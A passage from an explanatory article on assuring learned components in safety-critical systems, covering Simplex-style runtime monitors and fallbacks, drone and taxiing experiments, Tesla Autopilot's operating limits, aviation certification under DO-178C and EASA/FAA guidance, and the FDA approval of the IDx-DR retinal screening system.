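- a switch that passes on the commands of one controller at a time.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The revised text, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor and the fallback use it. The designer must also set an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit at which the monitor hands over to the fallback, so that the fallback has room to act.

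The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

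### When the monitor must switch

A monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour and only two feet away. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The monitor therefore needs to know the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as safe states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle in recoverable states from then on. The switching rule is:

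let the learned controller continue only if every state the vehicle could reach before the next check is recoverable; otherwise, switch to the fallback.

A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state will then still be in one at every later check, so the fallback can always take over. This holds whatever commands the learned controller issues, even random ones.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback can simply be to brake. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration, the car needs

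distance = v × t + v² / (2b).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of half a second, the distances are:

| Deceleration | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry road) | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 10 m | 67 m | 77 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 10 m | 200 m | 210 m |

On a dry road, the fallback must take over at least 50 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback whenever the gap is below 52 metres. If the learned controller could also accelerate at 2 m/s² in that tenth of a second, this threshold rises to about 53 metres.

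### The fallback's own operating envelope

The table also shows that the fallback works only under certain conditions. A monitor set for a dry road will also switch at 50 metres on a wet one, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h even though the monitor, switch and brakes all worked as designed. A monitor set for a wet road avoids this, but on a dry road it intervenes 27 metres earlier than necessary.

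Sensor range also limits speed. If the monitor can detect obstacles only 60 metres ahead, a car on a wet road has to stay below about 17.5 m/s (63 km/h). A declaration for this car would have to state a maximum speed, a minimum road grip and a minimum viewing distance, although none of these is a property of the neural network.

ASTM makes the same point with sets. The designer works out where each monitor can detect misbehaviour and where each fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The protected region is

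coverage = (states that at least one monitor covers) ∩ (states that at least one fallback covers).

The operator may use the system only inside this region, which is different from the test coverage discussed earlier. If this region is smaller than the intended region of use, Nagarajan and colleagues want developers to add monitors or fallbacks for the gaps, or forbid operation in them.

The learned controller's limits do not appear in the formula. A maker could therefore promise safety throughout the protected region, and separately promise that the learned controller does its job well in some smaller part of it. These promises are much easier to support than a promise that the network will very rarely fail. But ASTM warns designers against using the architecture to make up for a poor learned function. The warning is sensible, because a network that often triggers the fallback gives it more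 chances to fail.

Finding the recoverable states is the hard part for anything more complicated than a braking car. Engineers can calculate the whole region in advance, but this becomes intractable for complex vehicles, and the cautious approximations they use instead can leave out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every check, as Auto GCAS does when it compares a simulated pull-up with a terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues note that such predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of the recoverable region as the limiting factor in the switching rule.

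Simulating the manoeuvre also means that engineers no longer have to verify the fallback beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation are enough. In designs of this kind, the fallback proposes a manoeuvre and the monitor checks it. If a later proposal fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. The fallback can therefore be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. The proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

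### A taxiing aircraft and a drone

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early demonstration with a learned component, based on the 2017 version of F3269. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One adds up GPS velocities, another finds the painted line with image processing, and the third uses inertial sensors. The software relies on the monitor whose estimate has the least uncertainty, with priority given to GPS.

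It then compares the aircraft's position and the point where it would stop with fixed limits. Depending on the result, it commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft resumes normal taxiing.

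To provoke failures, Cofer's team trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides present individual runs without a failure rate, so they show that the handover can work but not how reliably.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has published more numbers, although its monitor did not control the aircraft. In October 2022, Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone at Cochstedt airport to imitate an air taxi approaching a landing pad. A network on board looked for people on the ground, played by mannequins. The researchers declared one set of conditions for the aircraft and a narrower one for the network:

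| Condition | Aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

During flight, the monitor compared sensor readings with these ranges using RTLola, a language for writing checks on data streams. Even a simple range on height above ground took some work, because satellite positioning does not measure that height. The software had to subtract the terrain's elevation, which it took from a map.

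The drone made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. On some flights, the researchers deliberately broke the declared limits by flying at 10 or 80 metres, flying at 15 m/s or tilting the camera by 45°. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Across these images, the detector found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images taken within the declared limits, it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct.

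A similar check barely helped the runway detector, probably because the detector didn't go nearly as far outside its limits as the drone did. At 80 metres, a person takes up far fewer pixels than at 50.

On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of adhesive tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone stayed within its declared height, speed and camera angle, so those checks could not reveal the fault. The images' brightness, saturation and entropy also hardly changed. But the share of pixels that the software counted as edges was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A threshold between these values would have caught the fault, though one flight with one kind of blur is limited evidence.

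The monitor's output went to a ground station, where an operator saw the video with detections and warnings drawn on it. Under the proposed design, a pilot would also see how many images the monitor had rejected in the last 30 seconds and decide whether to abort. The flights therefore tested the monitor but not the switch or the fallback.

A related paper by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describes a way to generate monitors automatically from a declaration. An engineer enters the ranges in a graphical tool based on the ISO format, and software turns each limit into an RTLola alarm. The researchers tried this on logs from the drone flights and on simulated flights of a Boeing 737. Someone still had to match each declared parameter to a column in the log by hand. The drone's log gave altitude in millimetres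 above sea level, so the range of 20 to 50 metres above ground became alarms below 200 and above 230 metres. A mistake at this step would make the monitor check the wrong range.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues suggest that when no sensor reports a condition, such as cloudiness or urban surroundings, the software could infer it from several measurements or look it up in outside data. They conclude that if the software can't determine a declared condition, the operator can't safely use the learned component. The same is true if a sensor fails.

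### When nothing independent can check the model

Auto GCAS can use a terrain map and the taxiing monitors can use GPS, but neither source shows whether a person is on a landing pad. The drone's monitor could check that the height was right and the image sharp. Under the declared conditions, the detector still missed 13% of the people, and nothing on board could detect those misses.

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network itself. For taxiing, they probably can, because the monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is about to leave the pavement, which is a simpler task than following the centreline smoothly. A monitor for a network that finds people has no such simpler task, because it must catch the network overlooking even one small person.

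The usual solution is to add a second sensor or method that works differently, such as a thermal camera, and land only if both find the pad empty. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception in this way. It favours different algorithms or sensors over duplicates because learned components can share faults.

A monitor can also share faults with the model it checks. If both use one camera, a dirty lens can mislead both, and if both run on one computer, a crash stops both. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and its guarantee requires the fallback and the switching logic to run correctly. The DLR team did not give the detector and the monitor independent hardware, but they kept both away from the flight controls. Their monitoring needed an unstable version of the flight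 software, so they ran that version on a second flight controller, where a crash could not bring down the drone.

### When the fallback is dangerous

A manoeuvre that saves the aircraft in one situation can destroy it in another, so the requirements for Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must not pull up during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when the nose is already too high relative to the airflow. It must also detect failures in the equipment it depends on, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

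Auto GCAS must also stay inactive during landings, which is when a runway detector would be in use. The natural fallback for a runway detector is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. An aircraft keeps sinking while its engines build up thrust, so the monitor has to trigger the go-around while the aircraft is still high enough. A go-around also burns fuel, and a system that keeps triggering them could leave the aircraft without enough to reach another airport.

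Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. A system with separate fallbacks may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in the process. A single integrated fallback can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Switching back and forth

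*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional Simplex design, in which the fallback keeps control for good once it has taken over. This is safe but wasteful if the problem lasted only a moment. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the network during operation and then return control to it.

Returning control too readily causes chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers, which wears out machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. A common remedy is to set different thresholds for handing over and returning control. For example, the braking car could hand over at 52 metres and return control only once the gap exceeds 70 metres. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. ASTM recommends preventing frequent switching and requires designers to ensure that the switch does not jolt the aircraft.

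False alarms make this harder. A runway monitor is expected to raise dozens of them on an average landing, and if each one triggered a permanent handover, the aircraft would rarely complete a landing. The software could wait for several rejections in a row before handing over, but for the car, half a second of waiting adds another 10 metres to the distance at which the monitor has to start reacting.

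People also lose patience with false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. To find out how late the system should act, its developers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that an intervention was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash.

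### Tesla Autopilot and the driver as fallback

Driver assistance shows what can happen when a manufacturer declares operating conditions that the software does not enforce. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is the fallback and has to supervise it throughout, which makes it a Level 2 system under SAE's J3016.

In 2016, a driver using Autopilot died in a crash near Williston, Florida. According to BloombergNEF, the road was divided but had occasional intersections, and Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads. The software still allowed automated steering at up to 90 miles per hour. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot impose rules, concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash.

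The NTSB also found that the system let drivers go for long periods without steering or watching the road (Fortune, 2017), which was inconsistent with Tesla's own warnings. The board also faulted the driver for inattention and overreliance on the automation. In terms of the switching rule, Autopilot was outside its declared conditions and its fallback wasn't ready, and the software did too little about either problem.

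Tesla responded that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and cited an earlier government study, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board* (2017). Even if Autopilot increased safety on average, that did not show it was safe on the roads where Tesla had advised against using it.

After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before the car warns a driver whose hands are off the wheel. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* notes that Tesla also made the timing depend partly on whether the car is on a preferred type of road. The software could evidently tell some roads from others, but Tesla used this to adjust warnings, while the NTSB wanted manufacturers to restrict where such systems operate. In October 2021, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's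 chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not responded to the recommendations, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

The board also asked federal agencies to verify that manufacturers had built in such safeguards, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the agency that can make rules for cars. Its July 2026 summary of its work on automated vehicles, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, covers Level 2 systems only under crash reporting. Companies reported 787 alleged crashes involving these systems between June and December 2025, but the total doesn't show how many happened outside the conditions the systems were designed for.

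Regulators are doing more to regulate driverless vehicles, which have to bring themselves to a safe stop if they leave their operating conditions. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. In June, the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a global United Nations regulation on fully driverless vehicles, whose draft required manufacturers to submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. NHTSA can also now attach operating terms when it exempts driverless vehicles from existing safety standards, and revise those terms as a vehicle's operational design domain grows or safety problems appear. For example, the first terms might allow only a small low-speed service.

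## Certification in aviation

Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before a new design carries passengers, whereas Tesla could sell Autopilot without first satisfying a regulator that the software would operate only on the roads it was meant for. For onboard software, aircraft makers usually get approval by following DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011.

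### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

Engineers begin by asking how much harm a failure could cause. The answer gives the software a design assurance level from A to E, and DO-178C sets more objectives for the higher levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Parts of the code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
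| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Much of the work is tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose the requirement is that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer writes a line that compares the altitude with 500, and a tester runs it at 499 and 501 feet. Reviewers can then trace the requirement to the line and its tests. They can also trace each line back to the requirement that justifies it, which exposes any code without one.

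A trained network breaks this chain. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that a designer cannot derive a network's weights from the requirements above them. The network may have thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and none of them corresponds to "find the runway".

The coverage rules also stop being useful, because the program that runs a network repeats the same few operations for every input. A single image can exercise all of the code, so a developer could report 100% coverage after one test and have learned almost nothing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, makes this point about the neurons as well, since every input exercises all of them to some degree.

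DO-178C relies on a disciplined process to keep mistakes out of software and does not require developers to measure how often the software fails. When part of that process is unavailable, certification has to depend more on measured performance, and the measurements are valid only for particular operating conditions.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which applies the discipline of DO-178C to data and training. In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on sampled data performs adequately on data it has not seen. The current definition, reproduced by Bezzecchi and colleagues, requires developers to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance".

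Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design running down the left side and testing up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the steps would be:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the detector's requirements from those of the landing system. They define its ODD, including the landing cone, and set the accuracy it must reach there.
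2. **Data management.** They collect and label images, check their quality and divide them into training, validation and test sets. The ODD determines which images they need.
3. **Preparation for learning.** They choose the type of network, the training algorithm and the performance measures.
4. **Training.** The algorithm adjusts the weights, and engineers use the validation images to choose between candidate models.
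5. **Verification of the trained model.** They run the chosen model on the test images, which must cover the ODD.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store each weight with fewer digits.
7. **Verification of the installed model.** They repeat the tests on the converted model and check that it copes with noise and other disturbances.
8. **Independent check.** They go back over the data and the learning process, and confirm that the images really did cover the ODD.
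9. **Verification of the whole system.** They test the detector together with the rest of the landing system, as they would any other equipment.

The model goes through verification twice because the trained network differs slightly from the one on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that any change to the aircraft's computer requires an analysis of which results still hold. A developer therefore has to tie an operating-envelope declaration to a particular model on particular hardware.

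In step 5, EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than it did in development. The simplest bound uses only the test set. If n independent test images come from the same distribution as the images in use, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 / (2n)).

With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 1% supports a claim that the true rate is at most 2.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images. Other bounds use the training error and the network's complexity, but for large networks they often exceed 100%.

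### What EASA asks about the operating conditions

EASA's objectives cover the operational design domain (ODD) from the first step of the W-shaped development process through to service. The applicant (the company seeking approval) first defines the ODD's parameters and links them to the operating conditions for the whole system.

The next objectives concern the data. EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed as they will be in use. The applicant writes down what counts as sufficient, then verifies the data against that standard.

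These two properties are hard to combine in one test set. Suppose a low sun shines straight into the camera on one landing in 1,000. A representative set would then need about 299,000 images, each from a different landing, to supply the 299 failure-free tests that support a 1% error limit for that condition. Collecting the difficult images separately requires far fewer images, but the applicant then needs one test set for the average error rate and another for the rare conditions, or has to reweight a single set.

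EASA wants the system to monitor during operation whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and whether its outputs stay within the expected performance. It should report departures to its users. Software can check the range during each landing and warn the crew. A change in distribution may show only after hundreds of landings, so the manufacturer or airline would have to look for it in recorded data.

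Separate objectives cover data recording, because engineers need the data to reassess safety during service and investigators need it after an accident. The applicant must also decide in advance which measurements would show that the original safety assumptions no longer hold.

When an applicant can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. These could include a monitor and a conventional backup, as in the Simplex architecture. EASA treats these measures as a supplement to learning assurance, so an applicant with a good backup must still check the data.

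In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants about the limits of the system's intended operating conditions, what the system should not be used for, the test evidence for normal and abnormal conditions, and how the company will detect drift. Answers to all of these questions, together with a firm performance figure, would make up most of an operating-envelope declaration.

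### Guidance, proposals and drafts

The European documents differ in legal weight, and none of them was a finished rule at the latest available reports:

| Document | Kind | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance | Published; used in individual certification projects |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
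| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications | Comments closed in March 2026; responses still awaited in September |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Still a draft in late October 2026 |

Issue 2 covers systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). These levels describe how work is divided between people and software, and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. EASA states that Issue 2 is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval. But under its AI roadmap, EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project where the ordinary rules do not fit.

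Proposed Issue 3 adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the person may be elsewhere or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge.

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it changes its rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, which apply to aircraft through EASA's own rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. When the first proposal came out, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that the second would follow in 2026.

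### The joint industry standard

Regulators generally leave the detailed methods to industry standards. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Fateh Kaakai, who co-chairs the EUROCAE group, was lead author on the flight-envelope study with the nested operating regions.

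*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The standard applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, provided the safety assessment assigns a level no higher than C or its equivalent on the ground. It does not cover human factors or information security.

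The draft treats one or more models, together with the software that prepares their data, as a single "machine learning constituent". The existing aircraft standards apply above the level of this constituent, while the new standard adds the learning steps within it and sets stricter objectives where a failure would do more harm. Once installed, a model counts as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A detector that sometimes misses runways can therefore be "correct" only in the sense that it meets its required error rate.

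The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot and missed its June 2026 publication target. In late October, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning in mid-2027, so early users of the standard may have to work without them.

### The American approach

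According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Europe works from standards down to applications, while the United States works from applications up to standards. The FAA prefers to use its existing rules where they are adequate and to settle new problems project by project. The FAA and the applicant record each agreement in an issue paper, which sets out how the applicant will show compliance.

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes in use. Engineers can check a learned model before release and must check each update again. A learning system could become worse after approval, and the FAA treats how to assure its safety as a research topic. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA estimated that it might take three to five years to develop internationally agreed methods for learned systems whose failure could do serious harm.

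One possible method is Overarching Properties, a framework the FAA has explored with NASA. It replaces a long list of required activities with three properties to prove. *Intent* means the specification describes what people want. *Correctness* means the system meets the specification under foreseeable operating conditions, so a developer has to describe those conditions here too. *Innocuity* means anything the system does beyond the specification is harmless.

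The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge. Much of the evidence for it normally comes from tracing code back to its requirements, which isn't possible with a neural network. Paul, Prince and colleagues have since developed an approach based on these properties in a report that GE wrote for the FAA.

The FAA is interested in runtime assurance but not yet convinced. It lists the method as a subject for research and wants answers to three questions:

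- Did the designers build the monitor's model of safe behaviour correctly?
- If the backup can guarantee safety, why not use it all the time?
- How confident can anyone be in the backup's guarantee?

The second question has a good answer in many cases, because the backup has less to do. Braking to a halt keeps a taxiing aircraft on the pavement but doesn't get it to the gate, and a go-around avoids a bad landing without landing the aircraft. The other two questions are harder, and a learned component makes them more pressing because the safety argument has to rely on the monitor and the backup where it can't rely on the network.

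### Approvals so far

The clearest example of an agreed route to certification is a small function, developed by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data, and test results. They then agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper.

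The function is at level D and only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. The paper covers only this use of a neural network, under several of the FAA's equipment standards. It establishes how to demonstrate compliance but does not approve a finished product.

The task also suits a first attempt because engineers can use a conventional algorithm to calculate a reference answer for any input and compare it with the network's. The runway detector has no such algorithm, so people have to label its images.

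The FAA also mentions ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that VerticalCAS imitates, as an example of machine learning already in aviation standards. But ACAS X takes its advice from a table in which engineers can check any entry, so it is a weak precedent for a network that interprets images.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, reported in September 2025 that EASA had applications from several companies, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's summary of its work a year later lists papers, proposals and research but names no approved product. The concept paper works through some realistic cases, including a camera-based landing guidance system from the Swiss company Daedalean, which is similar to the runway detector, and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing.

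### Are the limits too strict?

EASA will at first accept only components trained in advance on labelled data, with no items at level A or B. It also will not lower a component's level because the component is one part of a larger system. Some companies will find this frustrating, since landing and collision avoidance are among the most useful applications, and failures in them often have the most serious consequences. A runway detector that controlled an automatic landing would probably be at level A, while one that only drew a box on a display as the pilot looked out of the window might be much lower.

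Level C is a sensible limit, though, if test evidence has to make up for the missing trace, because it is about as far as direct testing can go. For large aircraft, regulators expect a major failure, the kind associated with Level C, less than once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in 10 million and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. Suppose a manufacturer ran a learned component in the background on 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, and saw no failures. Supporting the first figure with 95% confidence would take about a year, the second a century and the third 10,000 years.

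This doesn't justify keeping the limit, which is based only on the assurance level, for every kind of network. The proof for VerticalCAS covers every state in its declared region, and a regulator could reasonably allow more for a small network with such a proof than for a large one that interprets images.

Engineers have a stronger complaint about completeness. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center point out that EASA sets objectives for the ODD without supplying methods to meet them. The FAA has the same difficulty, since its research list includes the question of whether a designer can adequately describe a system's operating environment. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded MLEAP, a two-year project managed by EASA, to look for practical methods of assessing completeness, representativeness and robustness.

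A standard could solve part of the problem by setting the size of the bins and the number of tests in each. Once the regulator accepts these, checking whether a dataset covers a given list of conditions only requires counting, as in the VerticalCAS coverage study. Without such an agreement, two companies could divide the same ODD differently, one into coarse bins and the other into fine ones, and report very different coverage from the same images.

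No standard can settle whether the list of operating conditions is complete, so regulators have to accept a judgement that it is and then monitor how the system behaves. This is the main reason the recording and monitoring objectives matter. It is also a reason to start with functions like the altitude adviser, where a forgotten condition would only waste some fuel.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be transparent, open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that it does not accept the label "AI" as a reason for less control or understanding.

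Taken literally, this would exclude most networks that interpret images. EASA takes a softer position. It separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots need in flight, and asks for as much detail as each situation requires. If the network is fixed and the aircraft recorded the image, investigators can reproduce an error by running the same model on the same kind of computer, then alter the image to see what caused it. They may still be unable to say which other images would cause the same error, which an airline would need to know before flying again.

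A pilot needs to know when to stop relying on the box on the display, and has little use for an account of the network's weights. The declared conditions and a working monitor can help the pilot decide. But in tests on the runway detector, the monitors missed about half of its errors on ordinary images, so a pilot who took the absence of an alert to mean that the box was correct would often have been wrong. The association's objection is therefore hard to dismiss for any function that a pilot cannot check by looking out of the window.

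## Medical devices: approved uses, planned changes and performance in the clinic

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. No specialist has to review its result, and a nurse who takes the photograph usually can't tell whether the software has read it correctly. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*).

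### The approved use of IDx-DR

Medicine has its own terms for operating conditions. A device's intended use is its stated purpose, and its indications for use describe the condition and the patients the device is for. Contraindications are situations where nobody should use the device because the likely harm outweighs the benefit. For example, the trial of IDx-DR excluded people whose medication made them sensitive to light, because the camera uses a flash. The label may also restrict who may operate the device and with what equipment.

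The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, covers all four parts of an operating-envelope declaration:

| Part | What the summary specifies |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and no other eye disease |
| Patients | Adults with diagnosed diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms |
| Equipment | The Topcon NW400 retinal camera |
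| Images | Two colour photographs per eye, in focus, at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels |
| Operator | Health care staff, with a training programme on taking the photographs |
| Performance | 87% of diseased patients detected, 90% of the others cleared |
| Evidence | A trial with 900 patients at ten primary care practices |
| Response on exit | Advice on retaking the photographs, then a retest or a referral |

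A clinic can check most of these conditions before anyone takes a photograph. Naming a single camera is restrictive, but it avoids the problem the runway detector had with images from an unfamiliar source.

The software also checks each set of photographs before it looks for disease. Separate detectors examine focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is visible. In the trial, a rejection led to these steps:

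1. The software told the operator whether the problem was the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tried again, up to three attempts in all.
2. If the third attempt failed, the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and had up to three more attempts.
3. If those failed too, the system reported insufficient quality and gave no verdict on the disease.

About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops. Of the 852 people with a reference diagnosis, 33 (3.9%) never got a result. Ten of those 33 had the disease, a slightly higher share than among everyone else, so a clinic can't treat a failed photograph as a negative result. If the clinic refers all such patients to an eye specialist, as the warnings allow, 183 of the 208 diseased patients in the trial reach one (88%), compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home.

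The losses were also uneven across groups. Seventy-three participants had no usable comparison, including those the reference graders couldn't assess. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the other participants. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a direct comparison of those two shares suggests that the gap isn't due to chance alone.

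### What the trial supports

IDx paid for the trial, but the trial's design made it hard for the company to influence the result. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after a four-hour course. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients' eyes, and three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's output.

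Among the 819 patients with both results, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. This is true of the measured values, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity may be below the target. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. A manufacturer could justify about 82% as a guaranteed minimum sensitivity, like the minimum values on a chip's datasheet.

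The trial also shows how much a laboratory score can overstate a system's performance in the clinic. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to newly trained operators, who took worse pictures than professionals. The reference photographs also covered more than twice as much of the retina, so the graders could find disease that lay outside the software's images.

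When operators had the declared equipment and training, results were very consistent. In a separate study, three operators used two NW400 cameras to examine 24 people ten times each. For 23 of them, every result the system gave was the same.

As with a monitor's alarms, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct, and 24% of the analysed patients had the disease, partly because the researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar. At a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 30% of positive results correct. The label therefore needs to describe the trial's patients as well as its results, and the FDA requires this for devices of this type.

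### Approving changes in advance

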